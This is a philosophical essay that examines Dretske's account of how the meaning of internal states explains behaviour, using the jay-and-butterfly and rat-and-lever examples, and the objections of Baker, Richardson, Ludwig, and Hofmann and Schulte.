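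Whether something is a triggering or a structuring cause depends on what we want to explain. Ludwig points out that the electrician's work is a structuring cause of the heater's coming on tonight, but was a triggering cause of the thermostat's being connected to the heater. Dretske also counted things other than past events as structuring causes. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske (2004) says that moving a computer's mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and that the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. The hardware and programming are present whenever the cursor moves, whereas the terrorist may be far away when the bomb explodes.

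The jay is more like the car. The sight of certain wings now triggers C, which triggers the turn. C has this effect because it indicated bitter butterflies while the bird was learning. Dretske proposes that C's meaning is a structuring cause of the bird's behaviour, and leaves the triggering to neurophysiology. Baker calls this step circular because C acquires its meaning only through the recruitment that its meaning is supposed to explain.

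Ludwig argues that the division of labour would not protect reasons from biology even if it worked, because neuroscientists can describe structuring causes too. They can explain, for example, how the bad meal strengthened the connection between C and the neurons that turn the bird. One possible reply is that a history confined to the bird's brain would show that C was active shortly before the bird became sick, but we have to mention the butterfly to explain why. Lockery and Stich make a similar point about identical twin rats, only one of which presses the lever when the light goes on. A complete account of their circuits would not explain why the rats differ, because that depends on what happened to each rat in its surroundings.

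This reply helps with the second of Dretske's problems, since it shows how a relation to something outside the bird can affect what happens inside it. It helps less with the first, because biologists study environments as well as brains, and a biologist could fully explain the case of the jay and the butterfly without using the word "belief".

### Desires

A hungry rat will learn to press a lever for food, but a rat that has just eaten its fill is unlikely to. Dretske uses the hungry rat's readiness to learn to explain what a desire is. As Ludwig describes it, a pure desire for a result R is a tendency to form a link between an indicator and a movement when the movement leads to R. The rat wants food in the sense that getting food makes it more likely to repeat, in those circumstances, whatever it has just done. The content of the desire is R, the result that has this effect.

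Beliefs and desires therefore explain different parts of the same link. The rat's link starts from the state that indicates the light, because the food depended on the light, and it leads to pressing, because pressing brought food and the rat was receptive to food. Similarly, the jay's wish not to be sick would be a readiness to keep making movements that spare it from sickness.

We usually expect a desire to show why an action made sense to the person who did it, as Dretske's thirst should for his trip to the kitchen. Ludwig, citing Dennis Stampe, doubts that Dretske's theory provides for this. A readiness to be reinforced by beer explains how Dretske could form a habit of going to the fridge, but it is harder to see how it could make the trip seem worthwhile to him.

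### Magnetic bacteria

A butterfly's wings reflect light, the light forms a pattern on the jay's retina, and the pattern leads to C. If C indicates the butterfly, it probably indicates the light and the pattern too, and it is not obvious which of them C represents. Dretske discussed this problem in an earlier essay, *Misrepresentation* (1986), using the example of marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets.

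In the northern hemisphere, the magnets align these bacteria with the earth's magnetic field, which slopes downwards towards the north, so the bacteria swim along it into deeper water. This keeps them alive, because they thrive only where there is no oxygen, and the surface water is full of it (Feser, 2010). But if someone holds a bar magnet nearby, a bacterium may follow the magnet's field up to the surface and die. Whether its sensor misrepresented anything depends on the sensor's function. It did if its function is to indicate where the oxygen-free water is, but not if its function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

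Dretske answers by imagining a bacterium with a second sensor, which responds to the bright light near the surface. Either the magnetic field or the light can now put the bacterium into the state that sends it down. Neither cue is necessary, so Dretske concludes that the state does not have the function of indicating either one. The cues share a connection with oxygen, so the state represents oxygen-rich water.

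Dretske adds the ability to learn in order to exclude a critic's claim that the state represents "this magnetic direction or bright light". If the organism learns that warm water is also dangerous, the critic has to add warmth to the list, and the list will grow with every new cue. Dretske holds that the content does not change when the organism learns a new cue, just as the word "cow" keeps its meaning when a child who knows cows by sight learns to recognise them by their mooing. The content must therefore be the presence of oxygen, the one thing that stays the same as the list grows.

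The argument works only if content stays the same while an animal learns. This is plausible for the word "cow", which had a meaning before the child learned it. But a critic who thinks that the animal's internal state represents a list of cues can say that its content changes with the list. The argument also doesn't determine what the internal states of real bacteria represent, because these bacteria have only the magnetic cue. Richardson concludes that, on Dretske's view, only a creature that can learn has meaningful internal states.

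The jay can learn, but in our example so far only one cue, the wing pattern, sets off C. If the bird also learned to recognise bitter butterflies by their flight or smell, and these cues set off C too, Dretske would have a reason to say that C represents the butterfly and not the pattern.

### Monarchs and viceroys in changing proportions

The remaining difficulty is how reliable an indicator has to be. Stich discusses Dretske's example of birds that learn to avoid monarchs, which taste foul, and then also avoid viceroys, which look like monarchs but are harmless. C, the state that makes a bird turn away, indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, but only "monarch or viceroy" where viceroys are common. Stich imagines a region with both kinds of butterfly at one end, gradually fewer viceroys across it, and only monarchs at the other end. He asks where C stops indicating "monarch or viceroy"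 and starts indicating "monarch".

In Richardson's version, there are 100,000 butterflies at every point from east to west. They are all monarchs at the eastern end and all viceroys at the western end, and the proportion changes steadily in between. Suppose that the region is 100 kilometres wide, that both kinds trigger C equally easily, and that a bird meets them in proportion to their numbers.

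| Distance from the eastern end | Monarchs | Viceroys | P(monarch given C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 metre | 99,999 | 1 | 0.99999 |
| 1 kilometre | 99,000 | 1,000 | 0.99 |
| 10 kilometres | 90,000 | 10,000 | 0.90 |
| 50 kilometres | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.50 |
| 100 kilometres | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |

If indication required a probability of 0.95, C would indicate monarchs up to five kilometres from the eastern end, but if it required 0.99, C would do so only up to one kilometre. Two birds living a few metres apart, on either side of the boundary, could have the same brains and almost the same experiences, yet their states would represent different things. No fact about the birds or the butterflies determines where that boundary should be.

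Dretske replied that perfect reliability is the only principled standard. By this standard, C indicates monarchs only at the eastern end. One metre to the west, a single viceroy among 100,000 butterflies changes what C indicates.

This changes which cases count as mistakes. If a bird learns one kilometre from the eastern end, C can acquire only the function of indicating "monarch or viceroy", so the bird is not mistaken when it avoids a rare viceroy. A bird that learned at the eastern end and then flew west would be mistaken about the first viceroy it met. C seems able to misrepresent a viceroy only if conditions have changed since the bird learned. Rupert's exposition is more permissive, because he says that a state sometimes set off by horses can still acquire the function of indicating cows if cows made the animal's behaviour successful. This fits our intuitions better, but such a state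 never indicated cows in the strict sense, so indicating cows cannot be the reason learning recruited it.

Richardson objects that perfect reliability is never available. A strong wind could carry a viceroy to the eastern end. If we ignore such unlikely events, we have to say how unlikely an event must be before we can ignore it, which is the original question. He considers the reply that reliability might be perfect even if nobody could know it, and answers that the definition would then be useless in practice.

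The standard also does not specify which region to consider. If a bird lives at the eastern end and hunts evenly across the first ten kilometres, 5 per cent of the butterflies it meets are viceroys. For a bird that ranges over the whole region, the figure is 50 per cent. Stich originally complained that an animal's habitat sometimes has no sharp boundary. Requiring perfect reliability within the habitat does not supply one.

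Dretske admitted that he had no principled way to decide such cases, and said the problem "bedevils many areas of philosophy". He has a point, since nobody rejects the distinction between hills and mountains because some cases are unclear. But this defence works better for a theory that tolerates a little unreliability than for one that tolerates none.

The requirement of perfect reliability also raises a problem for the content we have given to C. Lockery and Stich point out that some monarchs have not stored the poison. If any of these are around while the jay is learning, C indicates that a butterfly is a monarch but not that it is bitter, so Dretske can't say that learning recruited C because it indicated a bitter butterfly.

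## Baker's argument that Dretske's account is circular

Suppose that every monarch the jay met while it was learning was bitter, so that C did indicate bitter butterflies. Lynne Rudder Baker argued that Dretske still could not explain the bird's behaviour by what C means. She made the argument in an article, *Dretske on the explanatory role of belief* (1991), and again in a book, *Explaining Attitudes* (1995). As Richardson reports it, she holds that Dretske has to accept two propositions:

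(a) C has meaning in virtue of its structuring causal role in the process from C to M.

(b) C has that role in virtue of having meaning.

C has a structuring causal role if something about C explains why C came to cause M. According to (a), C means "bitter butterfly" because learning put C in control of the jay's turning away, and learning did this because of what C indicated. According to (b), learning put C in control because C means "bitter butterfly". Baker concludes that (a) and (b) "form a tight circle".

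### Why Dretske needs both propositions

Dretske does not state (a) in these words, but he says that C has meaning because it has the function of indicating something. Baker arrives at (a) by asking where that function comes from. On Dretske's account, an indicator gets its function when learning recruits it to control a movement because of what it indicates, which is how it gets a structuring causal role. If C has its meaning because of its function, and its function because of its role, then it has its meaning because of its role. In a passage that Ludwig quotes, Dretske comes close to saying this himself when he identifies beliefs with the internal structures that "have acquired control over output" in virtue of what they indicate.

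Without (a), Dretske would need another source of meaning. Indication alone would not be enough, because it does not allow for error. A function assigned by a designer, like that of the thermostat's metal strip, would explain the meaning of one mind's states by appealing to another mind's intentions.

Dretske needs (b) because he wants reasons to be causes. *Explaining Behavior* is subtitled *Reasons in a World of Causes*, and in another passage that Ludwig quotes, Dretske concludes that the content of a belief helps explain the believer's behaviour. Without (b), C would still have a meaning, but that meaning would have nothing to do with why the bird turns away. In a passage quoted in *It Is What You Think*, Dretske says that our beliefs might then cause what we do, but their being beliefs would be as irrelevant to it as a brick's being made in Hoboken is to its breaking a window.

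Some philosophers could accept this. Richardson mentions that Segal and Sober doubt that a theory of representation has to give meaning an explanatory role. But Dretske said that a theory on which meaning makes no causal difference should be rejected at the outset, so he could hardly give up (b).

### From "indicates" to "has the function of indicating"

According to Baker, the circularity often shows in Dretske's wording. When Dretske is careful, he says that C means F because C has the function of indicating F. At other times he writes as if C meant F simply because C indicates F. Richardson finds the careful version on page 52 of *Explaining Behavior* and the looser one on page 88.

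The difference is easy to miss, and it can make a bad argument look like a good one:

Learning recruited C because C indicated bitter butterflies.

C means "bitter butterfly".

So learning recruited C because of what C means.

Both premises are true on Dretske's account, at least once the jay has learned from experience. But the conclusion follows only if indicating a bitter butterfly is the same as meaning "bitter butterfly", and Dretske's explanation of error requires them to be different.

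When a captain hires a sailor as a lookout, her good eyesight may explain why he hired her. Her being the lookout does not explain it, because she became the lookout only when he hired her. What C indicates is like the sailor's eyesight, and what C means is like her job.

Richardson traces the problem to recruitment. Dretske says that learning recruits C because of what C means, but also that C acquires its function, and so its meaning, "at the same time" as learning recruits it. Richardson finds it hard to believe that learning could recruit C because of a property that C gets only at that moment.

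Simultaneity is only part of the trouble. A heavy book on a cushion causes a dent for as long as it lies there, and few people find that mysterious. But the book could exist without the dent, whereas C could not have its meaning without having been recruited, because on Dretske's account its meaning partly consists in having been recruited.

Dretske might do better to say that recruitment is gradual. A rat needs many rewards before it reliably presses the lever when the light is on. After the first reward, the state that indicates the light has a little control over the paw, and perhaps it already has a little meaning. That meaning could help to explain why the next reward strengthens the connection, so no step would have to explain itself. However, meaning couldn't explain the first step, and for a jay that learns from one bad meal, the first step is the only one. It is also unclear what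 meaning would add to the explanation of later steps, since the connection between the light and the food was enough to start the process.

Defenders of Dretske, such as Godfrey-Smith and Hardcastle, sometimes say only that learning recruits C because C indicates F. This solves the timing problem, since C indicated bitter butterflies before the bad meal. But Richardson objects that these defenders are either hedging or have abandoned (b). Their version explains the recruitment by something C had before it meant anything.

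### Dretske's reply: two roles

According to Richardson, Dretske replied to Baker in 1991 that the role C's meaning explains is different from the role that gave C its meaning. Suppose the jay, having learned to turn away from monarchs, later learns to give an alarm call when it sees one. By then, C already has the meaning it got from its control over the turn, so that meaning could help explain why C comes to cause the call. Similarly, the captain might later make the sailor his navigator because she had been the lookout.

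In *Explaining Attitudes*, Baker answered that Dretske can't separate the two roles while he accepts (a). Richardson agrees with her but doesn't repeat her reasoning. We can support her answer by asking how C came to cause the call. Presumably calling was rewarded, and C was active at the right times because it indicated monarchs. But according to (a), this is the kind of history that gives a state its meaning. If the jay had learned to call before it learned to turn away, the call would have given C the same meaning. So it seems arbitrary to say that one role creates the meaning and the other results from it.

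The choice between the two roles isn't entirely arbitrary, because the jay learned to turn away before it learned to call. While the jay was learning to call, C's meaning consisted in what had happened when the bird learned to turn away, and that did not include the call. If Baker means that the two-role version is still circular, this argument doesn't show it.

On this reply, though, C's meaning can explain only what the jay learned after C acquired that meaning. The jay turned away from the butterfly before then, so C's meaning can't explain why it did. Nor can the meaning of the rat's internal state explain why the rat began to press the lever. Yet Dretske used cases like these to show how meaning explains behaviour. If the jay never learned to do anything else in response to C, C's meaning would not explain anything.

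### Richardson's repair: states on standby

Richardson accepts Baker's criticism but thinks that Dretske's theory can survive without (a). He agrees that if a state has a structuring causal role, it generally has meaning, but he denies that it needs such a role to have meaning.

Richardson imagines an organism that keeps any internal state that indicates something, because information tends to be useful. Each state has what he calls a *standby function*, which is to stand by until the organism needs the information it carries. A state on standby isn't connected to the muscles, so it doesn't cause movement. But it has the function of indicating something, which is what Dretske requires for meaning. Learning can then recruit the state because of what it already means.

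The jay might see monarchs for several weeks before it ate one. Its brain would keep C during those weeks, and C would already have a meaning when the bad meal put C in control of the turn. The captain's company might likewise keep a list of reserve lookouts before any ship had a vacancy.

Richardson has to explain how a state on standby differs from a tree ring, since neither controls any behaviour. He answers that nervous systems get rid of indicators that are never used, whereas nothing in a tree removes rings in this way. Newborn babies have far more connections between neurons than they will keep. Connections that often carry signals from the senses become stable, and those that never do disappear. A cat might start life with a connection that would respond to perfectly square mice, but it will lose that connection because it will never meet such a mouse. Richardson concludes that every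 indicator in a nervous system has a standby function, because the system eliminates those that don't do their job.

This evidence supports less than he needs. On his own description, a connection survives because signals often pass through it, which is different from surviving because of what the signals indicate. A connection that was often active but indicated nothing useful would presumably survive too. Dretske's theory requires that a state get its function because of what it indicates, and a process that responds only to how often a connection is used doesn't seem to meet that requirement.

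The conclusion also attributes representation very widely. If every indicator in the nervous system has a standby function, then the states in the jay's eyes represent butterflies as well. And if every monarch in the area is bitter, C indicates bitterness before the bird has tasted a monarch, so on this view a jay that has never eaten a butterfly could represent one as bitter.

### The sloth and the tree frogs

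Someone might object that standby functions depend on behaviour after all. An organism keeps these states because they may be useful later, so perhaps they have their meaning because of a role they will play. Richardson replies that many of these states will never play such a role.

The critic can appeal to potential roles instead, and Richardson responds with the case of a three-toed sloth. Tree frogs surprise the sloth several times by jumping in front of its nose and hopping away. The sloth's brain keeps a state that indicates tree frogs. But tree frogs have no connection with the sloth's food, predators or other sloths, so the sloth has no use for the information. Richardson says that the state represents tree frogs even though it has no potential to control behaviour.

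He has a second case for readers who think circumstances might change. A small prehistoric mammal sees a pterodactyl glide overhead a few times, and its brain keeps a state that indicates pterodactyls. A few minutes later a tyrannosaur eats the pterodactyl, which was the last of its kind.

The sloth's state could still become useful if a snake that hunts tree frogs, and sometimes bites sloths, moved into the forest. But pterodactyls are extinct, so if the mammal's state has a function, that function doesn't depend on any future use. Richardson is right about this. A fire extinguisher, for example, is for putting out fires even if it stays in its cupboard until the building is demolished.

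But fire extinguishers in general exist because people use them on fires. Similarly, if the sloth's brain has a mechanism for keeping indicators, this is probably because keeping them helped the sloth's ancestors find food or avoid danger. Richardson's definition itself mentions use, since a state on standby is waiting until the organism needs its information. So standby functions do seem to depend on behaviour, but on the behaviour of the sloth's ancestors rather than on anything this sloth does with this state.

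That kind of dependence doesn't bring back the circularity Baker alleges, because what happened to the sloth's ancestors can help give the state its function, and the function can then help explain what this sloth learns. The difficulty is to say what the state represents. If a falling leaf sets it off, Dretske needs a way to decide whether this is a mistake or whether the state's job was always to indicate anything small that moves suddenly. In the jay's case, he can appeal to the bad meal, which depended at least partly on the butterfly's being bitter. But for the sloth, nothing ever depended on whether the thing in front of it was a frog. The usefulness of indicators to its ancestors gives a reason to keep indicators in general, but doesn't determine what any particular one is supposed to indicate.

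Richardson also needs it to be true that learning recruits a state because of its meaning, and not merely because of what it indicates. He suggests a hierarchy in which simple mechanisms keep states for what they indicate, and more sophisticated ones select from states that already have a job. He is partly right. The bad meal couldn't have given C control of anything if the jay's brain had discarded C, so C's having been kept helps explain its recruitment. But the brain had kept many other states too, so C's having been kept doesn't explain why it gained control of the turn and the others didn't.

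### Does the circle close?

Two claims form a circle only if they connect the same facts, at the same time, under the same relation. The table applies the first two of these conditions to the three versions of the theory.

| Version | What gives C its meaning | What the meaning is supposed to explain | Same fact? | Same time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One role | Learning puts C in control of M | Learning puts C in control of M | Yes | Yes |
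| Two roles (Dretske's reply) | Learning puts C in control of M | Learning puts C in control of another movement | No | No |
| Standby (Richardson) | The nervous system keeps C | Learning puts C in control of M | No | No |

In every version, (a) is about constitution and (b) is about causation, even though Baker uses "in virtue of" for both. Because these are different relations, even the one-role version isn't, strictly speaking, circular.

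But it fails, because if C's meaning consists partly in C's having gained control of M, that meaning can't have given C that control, just as a woman's widowhood can't have caused her husband's death. Baker is right that Dretske can't consistently hold both propositions about a single role. The best way to put her point is that (a), if true, makes (b) false.

The other two versions, Dretske's reply and Richardson's repair, avoid this inconsistency. However, Dretske's reply leaves the first learned behaviour without an explanation in terms of meaning. Richardson's repair could explain that behaviour, but makes it much harder to say what C means.

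### Baker's alternative

In *Content and causation* (1995), the chapter of *Explaining Attitudes* on Dretske's theory, Baker also examines theories by William Lycan and Jerry Fodor and finds that all three have difficulties that "seem insoluble". Jennings, in *Practical Realism about the Self*, notes that Baker considered Dretske's the most detailed attempt to give belief an explanatory role. Its failure was part of her case against what she called the *Standard View*, on which beliefs, if they exist, are brain states or are constituted by them. The three failures gave her a reason to look for an alternative, though they don't show that every such theory must fail.

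Baker's alternative, *practical realism*, starts from everyday life, where we rely on other people's beliefs all the time. Jennings gives the example of a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing because she thinks the drivers believe they should stop. Baker thinks that practices like this justify saying that people have beliefs, whether or not neuroscientists ever find matching brain states. *Belief without reification* (1995), a later chapter of the same book, describes a belief as a state of a whole person and not of any part, such as the brain.

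Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*, explains that for Baker, someone believes something if certain counterfactuals are true of them, that is, if they would do and say certain things in various circumstances. Her example is Clyde, who believes there is beer in the refrigerator. If he wanted a beer, he would go to the refrigerator, other things being equal. We can add that if a guest asked for one, he would tell her where to look. His belief explains a trip to the refrigerator if the trip manifests one of the dispositions that make up the belief and he would not have gone without a set of dispositions of that kind.

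Baker does not deny that Clyde's brain moves his legs. Gall reports her example of a woman who writes a cheque to a charity to improve her social standing. Certain neural events have to occur for her to write the cheque, but none of them has to be her desire for status. If she hadn't wanted status, the neural events that moved her hand would not have occurred, and for Baker this is enough for the desire to explain what she did. She compares this to economics, where we accept that a rise in the discount rate can cause a fall in the number of new houses being built without needing a physicist to find the mechanism first.

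Many philosophers think that a belief must be a brain state to cause anything. Baker (1995), in *On standards of explanatory adequacy*, blames this view on a "hopelessly anemic conception of causal explanation". Her own principle, which Gall quotes, is that "causes are what successful causal explanations cite". This seems too permissive as it stands. Physicians once explained malaria by bad air from swamps, and draining the swamps did reduce the disease, but the cause was mosquitoes. Baker could reply that the explanation wasn't successful, because bad air without mosquitoes doesn't give anyone malaria.

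In 2001, Dretske responded by asking where beliefs could be if they were not inside the person. A five-dollar bill is money only because of laws and institutions outside it, but it can still be in someone's pocket. He argued that a belief could likewise be in the head even if its content depends on the outside world. Baker answered that "belief" is only a noun made from "believes that". There are people who believe things, and if we insist on giving a person's belief a location, it is wherever that person is.

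Dretske also accused Baker of moving in a "tight little circle" of her own. She introduced beliefs to explain patterns in what people do, but he suspected that the patterns exist only because we describe what people do in terms of beliefs. Baker denied this and said we can pick out the patterns in other ways.

The case of Clyde raises a related worry, since his belief consists partly in a tendency to go to the refrigerator for beer. But as with Ann's belief about the rain, the explanation still tells us something, because the belief includes other tendencies too. Clyde would also direct a guest to the refrigerator, and he wouldn't buy more beer on the way home.

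Gall is more troubled by the connection between these counterfactuals and the brain. Baker says a person's dispositions and her brain's dispositions are coordinated "somehow", by mechanisms that nobody understands. Gall thinks this leaves the gap between a person's reasons and her movements more mysterious than before. If scientists closed the gap by matching beliefs with brain states, they would seem to vindicate the Standard View.

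*In Defense of the Standard View* (Von Eckardt and Poland 2000) defends the argument that beliefs must be brain states, or be constituted or realised by them, because they could not otherwise cause behaviour. Baker had said this argument depends on too narrow an idea of causal explanation. Von Eckardt and Poland replace that idea with physicalism, roughly the view that everything is physical or depends on the physical. They argue that Baker's objections to materialism don't apply to their version of physicalism. Their strategy is attractive because Baker accepts that neural events move Clyde's legs, and a physicalist can ask how his belief could make a difference to his legs except through those events.

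Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that the meaning of a belief makes a difference. Gall reports Dretske's comparison of beliefs to coins. A coin makes a vending machine drop a can of ginger ale because of its physical properties, not because it is worth a dollar.

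## Whether meaning or past indication explains behaviour

Even so, the value of coins helps explain why engineers built the vending machine as they did. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* points out, they relied on the fact that almost anything with the physical make-up of a quarter is a quarter. But that was a fact about the coins already in use. The value of the coin that someone puts in today doesn't explain what the machine does, since the machine would also accept a good counterfeit.

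C seems to be in the same position. If learning recruited C because of what it indicated, and C acquired its meaning only afterwards, Baker's circle disappears. But then C's past indication explains why C causes M, and its meaning explains nothing. Ludwig argues that this follows from the form of Dretske's definition, so changing the timing will not fix it.

### Ludwig's derivation

If someone asks why you opened the window, you might answer that you wanted some fresh air and thought that opening it would help. In an answer like this, the reason comes after the word "because". So if Dretske has defined "represents" correctly, we should be able to put his definition after "because" and still have an explanation. We begin with the claim he wants to defend:

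C causes M because C represents F.

Replacing "C represents F" with the definition gives:

C causes M because learning recruited C to cause some bodily movement because C indicated F.

The word "recruited" already hints at why C came to cause a movement, which is what the sentence is meant to explain. Ludwig therefore replaces it with plain "causes":

C causes M because C causes some bodily movement because C indicated F.

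He then uses four letters to stand for the parts:

A: C causes M.
B: C causes some bodily movement.
D: C indicated F.
E: C causes some bodily movement because C indicated F.

The argument has five steps:

(1) Whatever explains why A also explains why B.
(2) A because E. (This is Dretske's claim, after the substitution.)
(3) B because E. (This follows from 1 and 2.)
(4) E is the claim that B because D.
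(5) B because (B because D). (This follows from 3 and 4.)

Ludwig calls (5) nonsense. Only a truth can explain anything, so if (5) is true, then "B because D" is also true. But then D explains B, and the further fact that D explains B does not explain B. So (5) is false if it is true, which means it is false. Since (5) follows from the other steps, at least one of them must be wrong, and Ludwig thinks (2) is.

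An everyday example makes the fault clearer. The streets may be wet because it rained, but nobody would say that they are wet because of the fact that they are wet because it rained.

### Is the first premise true?

Step (1) is open to question, even though C can't cause M without causing some movement, because an explanation of a specific fact doesn't always explain the more general fact that follows from it. If a guest leaves a party by the back door because the front door is locked, the locked door explains why she used the back door, but not why she left.

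The same can happen with learning. If C had always made the jay stare, and the bad meal replaced the stare with a turn, the meal would explain why C causes the turn but not why C causes any movement at all. The sea slug *Aplysia* is a real example, since its sensory neurons already produced a weak withdrawal before any training. So (1) is not true in general. It does seem true of our jay, because C had no particular effect on the bird's behaviour until the bad meal.

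Rejecting (1) doesn't save Dretske, however. E concerns only some movement, and Ludwig points out that this leaves open whether the movement is M. To explain the turn in particular, we would have to put M into the definition, so that C represents F if and only if C causes M because C indicated F. The substitution then gives:

C causes M because (C causes M because C indicated F).

This has the same fault as (5), and we reached it without using (1).

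A better objection is to deny that "B because D" can never explain B. Sunburn is a burn caused by the sun. If someone asks why Ann's shoulders are burnt, "it's sunburn" is a good answer, even though it means that her shoulders are burnt because they are burnt because of the sun. The answer is useful because it identifies the cause of the burn, which is the sun and not the fact that her shoulders are sunburnt.

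### Meaning as a pointer

Dretske made a similar reply to Ludwig in 1991, commenting on an earlier version of the paper at a meeting of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology. He suggested that a state's meaning is relevant to an explanation because it points to the features that do the causing. When we say that the jay turned away because C means "bitter butterfly", we would be telling people that C used to indicate bitter butterflies, and that this is why C now controls the turn.

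Ludwig finds this implausible and adds that it concedes the main point. If meaning is only a pointer, reasons are neither structuring causes of behaviour nor causally relevant to it in any other way. Dretske could hardly accept this, since he had insisted that meaning must make a causal difference.

Ludwig also asks why we would use the pointer when we could cite the past indication directly. Part of the answer is that we often know what people believe without knowing how they learned it, just as a doctor can recognise sunburn without knowing which beach the patient went to. But the doctor at least knows that sunburn comes from the sun, whereas most people who explain a trip to the fridge by a belief about beer do not know that they are pointing to a history of reinforcement.

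Dretske could remove the need for a pointer by defining meaning as past indication, so that C represents F if and only if C indicated F. Meaning would then explain why C causes M. But as Ludwig notes, anything that has lasted for a while has indicated something, and usually many things, so almost everything would have a meaning, including tree rings. If Dretske instead requires that what C indicated explains what C does, few enough things have meaning, but their meaning can't explain their behaviour.

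Another way to exclude tree rings may be to say that C represents F if C indicated F and now controls some movement, for whatever reason. On this definition, part of C's meaning existed before the bad meal and does explain what the meal did to the bird's brain. The other part, C's control of a movement, doesn't explain how C got that control. Citing the whole meaning is like saying that the window broke because a brick made in Hoboken hit it, which is true but includes a detail that made no difference. The definition would also give C a meaning if a tumour happened to connect C to a muscle in the jay's foot, although what C indicated had nothing to do with the twitching.

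### Hofmann and Schulte's three steps

So far, past indication has seemed to explain the behaviour that Dretske wanted meaning to explain. Hofmann and Schulte (2014) argue in *The structuring causes of behavior* that even past indication is not the real structuring cause.

Hofmann and Schulte first argue that Dretske is committed to meanings so fine-grained that they are deeply counterintuitive. They reason that if the bird behaves as it does because C means one thing and not another, then C's meaning has to match whatever made the difference during learning.

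Lockery and Stich show how this can happen. If only bitter monarchs punish a bird, then on Dretske's rule C should mean "bitter monarch", not "monarch" or "monarch or viceroy". Even if that may be acceptable, the same rule gives a strange result for a rat that gets food only some of the times it presses the lever with the light on. The rat's internal state would represent only the flashes that went with food, even though the rat also presses after the other flashes and the state doesn't differ between the two kinds. Lockery and Stich think any coherent theory should imply that the rat learned about the light.

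Hofmann and Schulte argue that even these finely divided meanings can't be structuring causes, because facts about what C indicated are better suited to that role. Those facts are part of what gives C its meaning, but they are distinct from the fact that C has that meaning. This conclusion is close to Ludwig's, but it doesn't depend on his five steps.

Finally, they argue that the real structuring causes are facts of co-instantiation. Co-instantiation is weaker than indication because, roughly, it requires only that C and F happened on the same occasion.

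We can test this with two jays that each eat one bitter monarch, vomit, and afterwards avoid butterflies that look like it. The first jay lives where every butterfly with that appearance is a bitter monarch. The second lives where half are viceroys, but it happens to catch a monarch. By Dretske's strict standard, C indicated bitter monarchs only in the first jay. But both birds learned the same lesson in the same way, because in each of them C was active when a bitter butterfly was in its beak. What C would have done on other occasions made no difference to the effect of that meal. The *Aplysia* experiments fit this conclusion, since the experimenters needed only to pair a neuron's activity with a shock.

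Dretske could reply that most learning takes more than one occasion. If a rat has found food fifty times when the light was on, a reliable connection between the light and food explains why the two kept coinciding. The second jay would probably start eating such butterflies again if it tried several viceroys in a row. So indication may still help explain behaviour, by explaining the coincidences. This seems right for the rat, but it doesn't help with a jay that learns from a single meal. The reply doesn't give meaning a role in explaining behaviour in either case.

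A critic could go further than Hofmann and Schulte and deny that even the butterfly plays a causal role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that, even during learning, brain states respond only to each other's local features, so nothing outside the head plays such a role. It suggests that Dretske might reply that if the butterfly had not been bitter, the jay would not have been sick, and C would not have come to cause the turn. That is a good reason to count the butterfly's bitterness as a cause, but the same defence doesn't work for meaning. C may be such that it would not have come to control the turn if it had not come to mean "bitter butterfly", but that doesn't show that its meaning was a cause. Similarly, if a woman had not become a widow that day, her husband would not have died that day, but her becoming a widow did not cause his death.

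Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, also traces Dretske's difficulty to the learning period, but for a different reason. Wu argues that a system can acquire the function of responding to an indicator only if it already has the relevant causal and functional organisation. The jay needs a brain in which C can become connected to its muscles. But a brain could be organised that way before any of its states meant anything, so this requirement alone doesn't show that Dretske assumes what he is trying to explain.

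### Past learning and present action

When the jay turns away today, its brain has already changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about a student, Lilian, who raises her hand to get the teacher's attention. If the meaning of her belief matters only to how her brain developed, it seems to matter only to something in the past, but we normally think that beliefs make a difference when we act on them.

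Ludwig asks us to imagine becoming convinced that someone, perhaps ourselves, had existed for only five minutes. We would still be comfortable explaining what that person did by citing reasons. On Dretske's view we would be wrong to, because the person has no learning history. Ludwig concludes that when we ask for someone's reasons, we are not asking about the distant past.

A defender of Dretske can object that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, that a person without a history could have beliefs. Ludwig answers that the ease with which we imagine the case is itself some evidence against Dretske. This evidence is stronger than it may look, because people stop accepting a forged banknote as money once they learn where it came from, but we would go on talking about the reasons of the person in Ludwig's case even though we know where that person came from. Still, this may show only that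 our habits of explanation are hard to give up.

*What does it mean to represent?* (2022) goes further, following the philosopher Mark Bickhard. It argues that if a state's content depends on history, the content is outside the system that has the state and can't play a causal role within it. The paper compares such a history to the first tile in a row of dominoes, which it says drops out of the causal explanation. This goes too far, because the first tile does help to make the last one fall. But once the second-last tile is falling, it no longer matters what pushed it. Similarly, the bad meal did help to cause today's turn, but only by leaving the jay's brain in a certain condition, and any other process that left it in that condition would have led to the same turn.

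One response is to look for content inside the bird as it is now. Noordhof proposed that content depends partly on intrinsic properties, which a thing has regardless of its history and surroundings. In *How Reasons Explain Behaviour*, Dretske (1996) admitted that Noordhof had found a defect in his account, which he had known about when he wrote the book. But he denied that Noordhof's alternative was a better theory of how content explains behaviour.

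Figdor (2003), in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?*, tries to keep Dretske's framework while giving meaning a causal role in the present. She reports a common complaint that Dretske explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, when his critics wanted to know how meaning helps to cause each particular movement. Dretske does not reduce behaviour to movement, because he takes the jay's behaviour to be the whole process of C's causing M. Figdor argues that we can extend this non-reductive view to states with content, and that their content can then play a causal role on each occasion.

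We might apply this to the jay by treating its belief as C's present activity together with C's history. The belief would then trigger the turn, because C does. But Dretske grants that C triggers M only through its physical properties. Similarly, a quarter has to come from a mint, but it works the machine only through its physical properties as a metal disc. Anyone who extends Figdor's proposal this way has to explain what C's history adds to today's turn that its present physical condition doesn't.

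### One belief, many acts

Even a perfect explanation of why C causes M would cover very little of what beliefs do. The jay's C has one effect, but a belief can have many. Ludwig's example is the belief that someone has insulted you. If you are timid, you may do nothing. If you are quick to anger, you may return the insult, hit the person, or start planning their downfall. Because what you do depends on your other beliefs and desires, which change, there is no complete list of the behaviour this belief could cause.

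Ludwig objects that if a state got its content by coming to cause a movement M, and later causes a different movement, its content is irrelevant to explaining why it causes the later one. Dretske also cannot treat all the possible reactions to an insult as one type of behaviour, because all they have in common is that the belief that one has been insulted can cause them. If we defined the behaviour as whatever a belief with this content causes, we could no longer use the behaviour to explain how the belief got its content.

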